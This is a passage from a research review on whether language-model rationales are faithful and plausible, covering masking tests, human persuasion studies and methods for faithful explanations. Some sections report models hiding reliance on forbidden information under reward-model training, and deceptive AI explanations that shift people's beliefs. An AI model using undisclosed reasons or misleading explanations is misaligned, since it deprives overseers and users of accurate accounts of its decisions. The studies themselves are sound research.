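Sufficiency rose in all 24 comparisons. A rise is normally a good sign, but Banerjee and colleagues argue that it is a sign of justification after the fact when comprehensiveness falls at the same time. In that case, the cited passages support the label well on their own, but the model could have reached the same label from other parts of the input.

A simpler possibility is that asking for explanations in English made the labels harder to change by masking, whatever the model cited. For Chinese FEVER with Qwen, masking the cited passages changed 93% of the labels when the model explained in Chinese and 50% when it explained in English. Masking everything *except* those passages changed 88% and 61%, respectively. Both kinds of masking changed fewer labels with English explanations in all 24 comparisons.

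This could happen because the request is part of the prompt that also produces the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a language model to explain itself can make its predictions less accurate. Accuracy hardly changed here, but a model can be equally accurate under two prompts and still respond differently to masked text. Citing fewer words, as in the umbrella example, could also lower comprehensiveness, but it wouldn't explain the rise in sufficiency, because the model would have less text to work from.

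Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by masking randomly chosen passages of the same length. If random masking also changed fewer labels under the English prompt, researchers could infer little about the evidence from the drop in comprehensiveness. *Lost in Interpretation* reports no such baseline.

Another difficulty is that these scores test the cited passages, not the written explanation. For a shorter version of the umbrella item, Qwen cited the same two passages in both languages. Masking them produces the same altered input whichever explanation accompanies them, so the test can't show whether one explanation describes the decision better than the other.

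The sentences also seem to have had little effect on which passages the models cited. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for the explanation before the passages instead of after, comprehensiveness changed by no more than 0.008. They take this to mean that the instruction to use English affects the whole response. If so, the fluency of the English sentence didn't cause the drop in comprehensiveness.

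### Are the more plausible highlights less faithful?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show how much a random baseline can matter. They build each highlight from the 20% of words that an attribution method ranks highest, and score it with a measure similar to the normalised sufficiency described earlier. In their example, a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive, and the highlight "gorgeous" and "seductive" scores 0.79. They then score 50 random word sets of the same size. If the highlight beats 46 of them, its *win rate* is 92%.

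Without this comparison, a high score can be misleading. Basu and Chakraborty also applied both approaches to steps in the written reasoning of ten large models. For Llama-70B on commonsense questions, ordinary comprehensiveness was 0.95, but the steps had a win rate of only 19%. Removing almost any text damaged the answer, so the high score wasn't evidence that the chosen steps were especially important.

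For each of three models, the correlation on e-SNLI between a highlight's win rate and its overlap with the human highlight was between −0.04 and 0.04. The correlation would be negative if more plausible highlights were less faithful. With about 400 items per model, a correlation weaker than about 0.14 could have been missed, but a strong trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility across items is unlikely in these models.

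The win rates depend on how the researchers remove words. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, the attention highlights had a win rate of 86.4% when the researchers deleted the other words and 42.6% when they replaced those words with words from other texts. Llama-3.2 wasn't among the three models in the correlation test, but the gap shows that researchers can't determine whether a highlight is faithful by using only one removal method.

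*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) found both plausibility and faithfulness in the explanations of prompted models. The study asked four open models to classify texts and then pick out the words that supported the label. On English film reviews, agreement between the models' choices and human highlights was mostly moderate, with scores of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tests that altered the input also supported the view that these choices were faithful. Attribution methods tended to pick formatting and structural tokens instead.

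This is evidence against a general trade-off, although film reviews are a favourable case. The word "gorgeous" is a good reason to call a review positive, and the model probably uses it too. For this task, Brandl and Eberle asked for highlights only when the model had classified the review correctly. This leaves out the reviews where a sensible reason is most likely to differ from the one the model used.

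### Training towards reasons people approve of

None of these correlations shows what would happen if a developer deliberately made a model's rationales more plausible. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, tried this with small classifiers of hate speech, tweets and film reviews. They added a second loss to the usual label loss:

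L = w₁ × label loss + w₂ × rationale loss, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The rationale loss rewards the classifier for giving the correct label a higher score on the human-highlighted words than on random words from the same text. Raising w₂ therefore changes which words the classifier relies on, so the attributions should change too. Resck and colleagues report that the attributions became more plausible and remained faithful, usually with only a small loss of label accuracy.

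This fits the earlier observation that the two goals conflict only when the classifier's reasons differ from those a reader would accept. If training changes the reasons, the conflict can disappear. For example, a classifier trained this way might learn to use both "running" and "sleeping" instead of "sleeping" alone. But training produces a different classifier, so the method doesn't make the original classifier's rationale more plausible without making it less faithful.

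The result can be worse when training rewards the text of a response without checking its reasons. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied *reward models*, which score responses in place of human judges. They gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems together with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the book's solutions. The reward model scored correct answers higher, but it penalised correct responses that disclosed using the book and couldn't detect undisclosed use.

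In another task, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, without relying on stereotypes. The model could write in its reasoning that it had considered the profession. The researchers also replaced the profession with "person" to see how much the profession affected the choice.

They first used the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. In the pronoun task, this raised the rate of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. It also made the answers depend more on the profession, whose effect on the stereotype rate rose from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but the share of responses that acknowledged the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

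The maths result is less clear. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% while acknowledgement of the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, but the reward model may just have selected better mathematics. The difference in accuracy with and without the relevant solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so selection doesn't seem to have increased reliance on the book.

Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model to prefer high-scoring responses to low-scoring ones. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden information affected the answers more after this training, while the model's disclosure of it rose by less than its influence or fell. This is the best evidence here that optimising for approval can reduce faithfulness, though the effect arises because the evaluator penalises the real reason, not because of fluency. The reward also changed the answers, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of making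 explanations more acceptable while the decisions stay the same.

### Comparing six medical models

Shailya and colleagues compared six language models, instead of altering one, by scoring their explanations on two medical datasets. Q-Pain contains patient descriptions with questions about pain treatment, and PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research. Biomistral, Meditron and MMed-Llama3 had extra medical training, and the other three were general models.

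| Model | Plausibility, Q-Pain | Faithfulness, Q-Pain | Plausibility, PubMedQA | Faithfulness, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomistral | 0.766 | 0.236 | 0.685 | 0.210 |
| Meditron | 0.656 | 0.192 | 0.637 | 0.181 |
| MMed-Llama3 | 0.771 | 0.317 | 0.735 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3 | 0.764 | 0.585 | 0.737 | 0.419 |
| Gemma | 0.794 | 0.234 | 0.742 | 0.645 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.713 | 0.196 | 0.634 | 0.281 |

Plausibility and faithfulness tend to rise together across the six models, with a correlation of about 0.37 on Q-Pain and 0.79 on PubMedQA. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, which would require a correlation above about 0.81 with so few models. Gemma's explanations are the most plausible on Q-Pain but score far below Llama 3's for faithfulness. These results give no sign of a general trade-off between models, but they are weak evidence that the two qualities go together.

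How much the correlation means also depends on how Shailya and colleagues built the scores. Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness mainly measures similarity to an expert's explanation, adjusted for the medical terms the two explanations share. If half of the medical terms in the model's explanation also appear in the expert's, the similarity is multiplied by 0.5^0.2, or about 0.87. Correctness also depends on whether a larger model, Llama 70B, can infer a question like the original from the explanation.

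Consistency measures how stable the similarity to the expert's explanation is when the researchers repeat or paraphrase the question. It was at least 0.96 for every model, so it adds almost half a point to each plausibility score and barely distinguishes the models. A model that gave the same useless explanation every time would score high on consistency. None of these components uses people's judgments of whether the explanations are convincing.

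The published description divides faithfulness into three components. One measures whether the explanation can be used to answer questions generated from it. For *counterfactual stability*, Llama 70B rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the tested model answers again with the rewritten text. The tested model scores highest if it changes its answer. For *contextual faithfulness*, the tested model names five important keywords and the researchers remove them. The model should answer "unknown" when all five are gone, and its score is the share of "unknown" answers when the researchers remove one keyword at a time.

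The published faithfulness scores appear to leave out the question-answering component. For 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the score equals the average of counterfactual stability and contextual faithfulness, to within rounding.

The plausibility and faithfulness scores share no component, so they aren't correlated by construction. But both depend on Llama 70B, and both drop when a model can't follow instructions or writes irrelevant text. Shailya and colleagues report that Meditron often wrote dialogue instead of answering and that Phi-3.5 often went off topic. Differences in general competence could explain much of the correlation.

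The faithfulness tests can also give misleading scores. A model that accepts any claim in the prompt does well on counterfactual stability, whatever the reason for its first answer. A model that often answers "unknown" does well on contextual faithfulness, and Shailya and colleagues attribute one of Meditron's better scores to this habit. But a model that correctly relies on several independent symptoms loses points if it can still answer after one is removed.

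They combine the two qualities into a single trustworthiness score, the harmonic mean:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

In the formula, P is plausibility and F is faithfulness. For Gemma on Q-Pain, it gives 0.36, well below the ordinary average of 0.51, because it penalises a large gap between the two. The combined score may help someone choose a model, but it doesn't show which quality is low. A model with the two scores reversed would also get 0.36, though a user would face a very different problem.

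The larger study by Siegel and colleagues also suggests that better models are more faithful, but it didn't measure plausibility. The negative result in *Lost in Interpretation* and the positive one in *LExT* are compatible because the two papers address different questions with different tests.

### Holding the classifier fixed

Together, these studies support the claim that plausibility and faithfulness can conflict when an evaluator disapproves of the model's real reason and can't check whether the stated one is true. They don't support the broader claim that greater plausibility generally reduces faithfulness. They also don't isolate the effect of fluency, because none of them varied it while keeping the classifier the same. The closest experiment varied only the length of the explanations.

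Pressure to write fluently can reduce a rationale's faithfulness only if it changes what the rationale claims, for instance by replacing an awkward reason with a familiar one or by leaving out a complication. If an editor turns "Child does not imply daughter" into "The child might not be the woman's daughter" and the claim stays the same, the new sentence describes the classifier as accurately as the old one.

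To test whether polished prose makes rationales less faithful, researchers could record a classifier's labels and then freeze it. They would ask a separate writer for several rationales for each label, some in plain prose and others in polished prose. Readers would rate fluency and plausibility separately. The researchers would turn each rationale's claims into predictions about edited inputs and run those inputs through the frozen classifier. If the polished rationales led to more false predictions, the polished prose would have reduced faithfulness.

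## Studies of people who read rationales

A misleading rationale does harm only when someone relies on it. A reader who sees plausible reasons for a wrong label may accept the label more readily, or may find the mistake by checking the reasons. Researchers have studied both possibilities by giving people fluent text from language models and recording how it changes their judgements.

### Arguments for and against the same answer

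Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether such text could change people's minds on commonsense questions, which most adults can answer without help. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQa, which covers social situations. For each question they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o then wrote two short rationales for each answer, one for and one against its plausibility. They instructed it to defend the assigned side "no matter what". They chose GPT-4o because annotators in a small pilot had preferred its rationales to those of three other models.

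One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". The rationale for this answer describes a bedroom as a private space, while the rationale against it describes a bedroom as a communal space in many households.

Raters in the United States, all with a university degree, scored each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw it with the rationale in favour, the rationale against or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The ratings without a rationale came from an earlier study led by Palta. The first row of this table is derived from the changes that the new paper reports.

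| Rationale shown | Social IQa, correct answer | Social IQa, wrong answer | CommonsenseQA, correct answer | CommonsenseQA, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| In favour | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than a point, and arguments for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. Some of the effective arguments were poor. In one item, Riley has covered their arms with a blanket, and the question is what Riley needed to do first. The correct answer is "get a blanket from the closet". GPT-4o's argument against it was that Riley already had the blanket, so any fetching must have happened earlier. That is a reason to accept the answer, but the answer's average rating fell by 3.2 points.

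Oddly, arguments *for* correct answers lowered their ratings too. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a text argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers infer that it is only plausible. Or the raters in the earlier study may have been more generous. Comparing the second and third rows avoids this problem, because both come from the new study. Ratings were 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one.

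Someone who relies on rationales needs to tell right answers from wrong ones. Without rationales, the average gap between ratings of correct and wrong answers was 1.77 points on Social IQa and 1.94 on CommonsenseQA. With rationales, it was between 0.87 and 1.46, even when raters saw both sides. If the two groups of raters are comparable, the rationales made people worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, which they could already do without them.

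GPT-4o hadn't chosen any of these answers, so its rationales could be neither faithful nor unfaithful accounts of a choice, but they still persuaded people. A self-rationalising classifier, by contrast, gives readers a rationale only for the label it chose. When that label is wrong, readers are in much the same position as the raters who saw an argument for a wrong answer.

### Reasons for a wrong verdict

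A label can persuade people even without a rationale, because they may trust the system that produced it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of the label from that of the rationale. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation.

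GPT-3, a model now several generations old, wrote the explanations by completing "This is true because" or "This is false because". Each headline therefore had an honest explanation supporting the right verdict and a deceptive one supporting the wrong verdict. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so readers could not easily have told them apart by style.

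A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the explanation increased it by more than 40% in both cases.

Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may have made the deceptive explanations more persuasive. A simpler possibility is that many people's first ratings already leaned toward the correct answer, so honest explanations had less room to change them.

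Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was true. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were significantly less convincing when they were invalid, and the researchers found no sign that the invalid ones affected participants. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

In another hypothetical example, a headline claims that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis, and an AI assistant defends it by naming two real manufacturing processes and attributing greenhouse gases to them. A careful reader can spot the flaw in the argument's logic from the text alone, since producing some emissions doesn't make an industry the leading cause. But checking the premise that these processes emit those gases takes outside knowledge that few readers have.

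People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline tended to believe false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation. The study measured only how much people thought they knew, so some may have been overconfident.

### Length and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied rationales that models wrote for answers they had chosen themselves. A model first answered a multiple-choice question, and a second prompt then asked it to explain its answer, so the rationale couldn't have influenced the choice.

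Across all the experiments, 301 participants saw questions with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The multiple-choice questions came from a collection of school, university and professional exams. People without the relevant training do little better than chance on these questions, so most participants had to judge the answer by its explanation. GPT-3.5 had answered 55% of the selected questions correctly, and PaLM 2 had answered 50%. A version of GPT-4o answered a third group of questions, on trivia.

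The researchers also recorded the probability that the model gave to its answer. They call the difference between this probability and a reader's estimate the *calibration gap*. In a hypothetical case, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, but a reader of the explanation puts it at 0.95. With the models' default explanations, participants tended to overestimate how often the answers were right.

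In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This result is relevant to fluency because a model can lengthen a rationale without more evidence for its answer.

Palta and colleagues found almost no relationship between a rationale's length and the change in ratings. This does not rule out an effect of length in other settings. GPT-4o's rationales were at most two sentences long, so their length varied little, and readers could judge the answers for themselves. Length may matter more when readers have little other information about the answer.

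The calibration gap narrowed when the explanations opened with words that matched the model's probability, such as an expression of doubt when that probability was low. People also became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The opening words then accurately conveyed one part of the model's computation, the probability it assigned to its answer, but the reasons that followed could still be made up.

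### When readers can open the evidence

The participants in these studies had no documents to check the arguments against. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave participants documents and asked 208 people to use an AI fact-checking system on eight claims. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had labelled each claim true or false based on two documents, which participants could open with a click. Half of its predictions were correct, and its stated certainty was high for some and low for others among both the correct and the incorrect predictions.

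One group read explanations of the verdict, which quoted or summarised the documents. Another read explanations of the model's uncertainty, which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted. A control group saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. For each claim, participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research.

In early trials, the researchers asked people to judge the claims themselves. They often read the documents and ignored the system, so the researchers changed the question to make participants evaluate the system's prediction.

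| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct prediction | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used a wrong prediction | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Based the decision on the documents | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Based the decision on the explanation | 34.4% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The percentages for documents and explanations in the third and fourth rows are averages of what participants reported for each claim. Participants could name several sources. In the control group, "explanation" means the sentence that restated the verdict and certainty.

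Participants used correct predictions about twice as often as wrong ones in all three groups, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The study had no separate accuracy score, but we can calculate one by counting a decision as correct if the participant used a correct prediction or held back on a wrong one. By this measure, participants decided correctly 69% of the time without an explanation, 68% with the verdict explained and 70% with the uncertainty explained. These figures slightly understate how well participants decided, because holding back on a correct prediction is more a cautious choice than a mistake.

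The explanations neither improved people's decisions nor clearly made people more gullible. Warren and colleagues designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it can't rule out a small one, such as the four-point rise in participants' use of wrong predictions when they read an explanation of the verdict.

Participants who had an explanation were much less likely to open every document, yet they decided about as well as the control group. This suggests that a written rationale can save readers effort by pointing to the important passage. But participants who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the documents less, though both correlations were small. The people most likely to accept a bad explanation may therefore also be the least likely to check it.

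Some participants used the explanations to find mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others relied on weaker clues. The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable.

Access to evidence may protect people from persuasive explanations. The contrast between the fact-checking study and Danry's results is consistent with this, but the two studies differed in many other ways, including the models, the wording of the explanations and the decision people had to make. All the participants in the fact-checking study could open the documents, so we don't know how they would have decided without them. Warren and colleagues also warn that an explanation that quotes evidence selectively could be very persuasive, especially when the documents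 are long or complex.

### Checking a label and auditing a classifier

One of the eight claims was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system labelled this false with only 31% certainty. Its explanation quoted a document's statement that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy "in three years or less".

A reader who wants to know whether the label is right can open the document, find the quoted sentence and see that it contradicts the claim. If the document is reliable, the argument holds no matter who wrote it, so the same quotation from a second model or a human editor would be just as useful. We call this use of a rationale *checking the label*.

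*Auditing the classifier* means finding out why it chose the label, usually to predict how it will treat other inputs. Suppose the model labelled the windmill claim false because it contained the word "never", much as the earlier classifier relied on "sleeping". The quotation would still be a good argument for the label. But an auditor who mistook it for the model's reason would not know that the model might reject the true claim "Coal plants never run without producing carbon dioxide".

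A reader who is checking a label needs the input, the documents and enough knowledge to follow the argument. Auditing the classifier requires different evidence, which comes from editing inputs or examining the model's internals.

A written rationale can help a reader check a label even if it isn't faithful to how the classifier chose that label. In natural language inference, for example, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" lets a reader confirm that a label is sensible. This may be very useful to someone reviewing hundreds of labels. A developer could reasonably offer such a sentence as an argument for the label, as long as the interface doesn't present it as the reason for the classifier's decision.

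However, faithfulness can also help a person who only wants to check the label. If the system had written "The claim contains the word *never*", most readers would have distrusted the verdict and opened the documents. The better argument removes that warning. This does no harm in the windmill case, because the argument is sound and the label is correct. But when a classifier reaches a wrong label for a bad reason and then defends it with a plausible argument, the reader loses a clue that could have exposed the error.

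Rationales are also harder to check for readers who know less or have fewer sources. Most of Steyvers's participants could not answer the exam questions, and Danry's participants had no sources to consult. Readers in that position can't verify the argument, so they have to decide how far to trust the system. That depends on how reliable the system is on similar questions, which an audit might reveal. An unfaithful rationale is therefore most dangerous to readers who can't check its argument, even if they only want to know whether the label is right.

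### What readers cannot see

None of these experiments compared faithful with unfaithful rationales. GPT-4o and GPT-3 wrote what they were instructed to write, the exam explanations came after the answers, and Warren and colleagues lightly edited some of the explanations before using them. The results show how people respond to arguments from a language model, but not whether they notice when a rationale misdescribes a decision.

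Asking readers to rate more rationales wouldn't show whether the rationales are faithful, because readers can't see the computation. The two classifiers in the beach example output the same label and sentence, so a reader has no reason to rate their rationales differently. Averaging the ratings of a thousand readers would measure plausibility more precisely, but it wouldn't help identify which classifier wrote the sentence. The same holds for the bilingual raters in the study of English explanations, who judged only how convincing the explanations were.

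The information that prediction tests provide about the classifier comes from its answers on other inputs, not from anyone's approval of the rationale.

Ratings can be a poor guide even to usefulness. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (2022), Kunz and colleagues compared explanations from a model that only wrote explanations with those from a self-rationalising model, using models of the generation before today's prompted systems. The first model's explanations scored higher for validity, factual correctness and similarity to human explanations, but they were no more useful to a classifier predicting the label. Kunz and colleagues observed that the self-rationalising model tended to invent details, which most measures penalise but which may have given the classifier helpful context.

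## Attempts to make fluent rationales faithful

Ordinary training teaches a model to write rationales by imitating human-written sentences, but gives it no information about how the classifier reached its label. Some teams have tried to supply that information by giving the model highlighted parts of the input, and others by training it on measurements of the classifier's behaviour. An older line of work edits sentences extracted from a source text into better prose.

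A higher faithfulness score is weaker evidence of faithfulness if the method was trained to improve that score. Showing that a rationale is both faithful and fluent also requires checking how it reads.

### Giving the writer a highlight

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, built a system called G-Tex on T5 and on BART, a similar language model. They first trained one copy of the model only to predict labels. They then used its attention weights, which determine how strongly the representation of one word draws on another, to score single words, pairs of words from the two parts of the input, or pairs of phrases. In the beach example, a high weight between "running" in the premise and "sleeping" in the hypothesis would give that pair a high score.

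They then turn the highlight into a graph. Every token is a node, and links join the tokens that the highlight puts together. For single words and word pairs, they keep only the top 30%. Finally, they insert a new layer into a second copy of the model, three quarters of the way through the part that processes the input. For each token v, the layer computes:

h′(v) = σ(W [h(v), average of h over the tokens linked to v])

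Here h(v) is the list of numbers that represents the token, W is a set of learned weights and σ is a simple fixed function. By the time the model starts writing, the representation of "sleeping" would therefore include some information about "running". The second copy uses the ordinary loss to learn to output labels and human explanations.

This design has two weaknesses. The highlight describes the first copy of the model, but the second copy chooses the label that the rationale defends. Also, the graph gives the writer better information about a classifier, but the loss still rewards the writer for matching the human sentence, whether or not it uses that information. If the first copy relied on "sleeping" alone, the highlight might reflect that, but the writer would still minimise its loss by producing "A person cannot sleep while running."

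The faithfulness of the highlights is also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues chose attention because an earlier study had found it more faithful than other methods on e-SNLI and ECQA, but it had lower comprehensiveness than LIME on DeYoung and colleagues' film-review dataset.

They tested the rationales with the word-insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, which was not used in training. The table compares G-Tex with the same models after ordinary training. For each dataset, it uses the kind of highlight that gave the fewest failures (phrase pairs for e-SNLI and single words for ComVE). The first column of figures is calculated by dividing the third by the second.

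| Model, dataset and training | Items whose label changed | Of those, rationale omitted the word | Failures among all items | Similarity to human rationales (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI, ordinary | 37% | 47.7% | 17.7% | 15.4 |
| T5, e-SNLI, G-Tex | 30% | 33.3% | 10.1% | 16.3 |
| BART, e-SNLI, ordinary | 39% | 57.7% | 22.5% | 15.7 |
| BART, e-SNLI, G-Tex | 32% | 45.2% | 14.6% | 16.5 |
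| T5, ComVE, ordinary | 75% | 92.4% | 69.0% | 7.6 |
| T5, ComVE, G-Tex | 63% | 90.5% | 57.5% | 9.0 |
| BART, ComVE, ordinary | 77% | 91.1% | 70.5% | 10.1 |
| BART, ComVE, G-Tex | 66% | 87.9% | 58.3% | 10.6 |

The largest improvement was 12.2 points, for BART on ComVE, but about ten of those points came from labels changing less often, which doesn't make the rationale more faithful. When BART's label did change, the rationale still omitted the inserted word 88% of the time. The e-SNLI results are more convincing because the omission rate itself fell by 12 to 15 points.

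A rationale generator that only learned to repeat more of its input would also improve on this test. That seems less likely here, because Yuan and colleagues report that human raters found G-Tex's rationales less redundant and better overall. BLEU also rose slightly, but it doesn't measure fluency.

The choice of highlight matters a lot. On ComVE, guiding T5 with word or phrase pairs raised failures from 69% to about 77%. Every ComVE input begins with the same question, so links between the question and the two statements probably carry little information.

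The main drawback is lower label accuracy on some tasks. With phrase pairs, T5's accuracy on e-SNLI rose from 84.5% to 90.0%, but BART's on ECQA fell from 56.9% to 44.4%. Yuan and colleagues call their accuracy better than or comparable to the baselines, which isn't true of that ECQA result. The gain on e-SNLI may arise because a trained classifier's attention reveals which label it chose and the graph passes that label to the second copy, much as the position of marked words could in a Trojan explanation.

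### Explaining why a fact-checker is unsure

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, use highlights without any further training. Their method, CLUE, explains why a language model is unsure whether two pieces of evidence support a claim, refute it or do neither. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the three label probabilities:

u = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

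The entropy of a model's label probabilities is 0.39 when they are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and 1.05 when they are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

CLUE then uses attention weights to find linked phrases between the claim and each piece of evidence, and between the two pieces of evidence. GPT-4o labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three highest-scoring pairs go into the prompt, and the model generates a verdict and an explanation of how the agreements and conflicts affect its confidence.

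A stronger version also steers the model's attention while it writes. Sun and colleagues switched off attention heads (the components that compute attention weights) one at a time to find the 100 that most affected the model's uncertainty. In those heads, they then multiplied the weight on every token outside the chosen phrases by 0.01 and rescaled the rest.

To test faithfulness, the CLUE paper adapts the correlational test of Siegel and colleagues, measuring how much an inserted word shifts entropy instead of label probabilities. CLUE doesn't train on this test. The HealthVer dataset contains health claims, and the DRUID dataset is closer to everyday fact-checking.

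| Model and dataset | Ordinary prompt | Phrases in the prompt | Phrases and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

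The ordinary prompt asks for conflicting passages but doesn't supply them, and its explanations tended to mention the *less* influential words. CLUE's explanations tended to mention the more influential words in all six cases, but the best correlation, 0.102, accounts for only about 1% of the variation. A score near 1 may be impossible if most random words hardly affect the entropy, so the improvement over the ordinary prompt is easier to interpret than the score itself.

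The models also used only some of the supplied phrases. With steering, Qwen's explanations on HealthVer covered 44% of the supplied phrase pairs, and 53% of the pairs they mentioned had not been supplied.

Twelve readers ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each version of CLUE. CLUE came first 68% of the time for overall quality, 73% for helpfulness and 76% for avoiding redundancy. These figures appear to pool the two versions, because CLUE's share and the ordinary prompt's share add up to about 100%. Since CLUE supplied two of the three explanations, random ranking would have put it first 67% of the time. So the result for overall quality shows no preference, and the others show a modest one. However, Sun and colleagues report that both versions ranked above the ordinary prompt, though agreement between readers was moderate to low.

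The steered version had the highest faithfulness scores, but readers ranked the unsteered one slightly higher for overall quality. Sun and colleagues call this a mild trade-off and suggest that sticking closely to the extracted phrases made the text less fluent. This is plausible because an explanation built around fragments is likely to read badly, and in 35 of 150 phrase pairs checked, at least one phrase was incomplete or meant little on its own, such as "D" in place of "vitamin D", or "is not".

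This is the most direct suggestion so far that fluency and faithfulness compete, but readers weren't asked about fluency, and the difference in ranking was small. If the two do compete, the problem lies in the extraction. A method that found the whole phrase "vitamin D" could improve the prose without making the explanation less accurate.

### Checking each claim in a narrative

A language model can also put an attribution for a separate predictor into words. Kamalov (2026) studied this with patient data instead of text in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. The predictor uses six kinds of data, including brain scans, genetic data and cognitive tests, to estimate whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Shapley values, a standard form of attribution, divide the prediction among the six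 kinds of data, and a language model turns the values into a report for a clinician.

The narrator works from explicit numbers, so a program can check its claims. For a claim that a scan raised the predicted risk, the program checks the sign of the scan's attribution. Some claims are about missing tests, for example that a spinal fluid test would change the assessment. To check these, Kamalov hid data from the complete records of 307 patients, then restored it and observed whether the prediction changed.

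Four language models wrote 51,200 reports, in which only 27 to 41% of the claims about whether a missing test would matter were correct. A loop that checked claims against the predictor raised this to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for a commercial one. Because the loop targets this kind of claim, the result shows that verification can work, but not that the reports became more accurate in general.

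Verification didn't improve another kind of accuracy, which was how often the open models' claims about available data matched the attribution. The rate was between 86 and 88% with or without verification. The rule-based checker had missed most errors about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk, and only a second check by a language model found them.

A report can misstate the attribution, and even a perfectly accurate one would repeat the attribution's mistakes. When data was missing, the predictor filled in a substitute, and 12 to 23% of the attribution went to evidence that nobody had observed. The larger this share, the more likely the report was to cite missing data as evidence.

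When the prompt asked for prose, 3.0% of reports on complete records described available data as missing, but this never happened with a structured template. Free prose may give a narrator more room to invent. The study's five main measures concern faithfulness, so they can't show how much the template reduced readability.

### Training on one-word explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, train a model to explain its label with the input word that most influenced it. To find that word, they erase each word in turn and measure how much the probability of the model's label falls, which is the comprehensiveness of a one-word highlight. Unlike a human rationale, this training target depends on the classifier's behavior, and it explains the classifier's label even when that label is wrong.

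A one-word explanation can still fail to distinguish classifiers that reason differently. In the invented probabilities for the beach example, erasing "sleeping" lowers both classifiers' probability of contradiction by 0.61. Erasing "running" lowers it by 0.56 for the comparing classifier but doesn't change it for the shortcut classifier. Both would learn to give the same explanation, because "sleeping" is the most influential word for each.

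Doi and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from the models' earlier training. In the test, the model named one word in a new text. The explanation counted as faithful if erasing that word changed the label.

| Model and task | Faithful, before | Faithful, after | Label accuracy, before | Label accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
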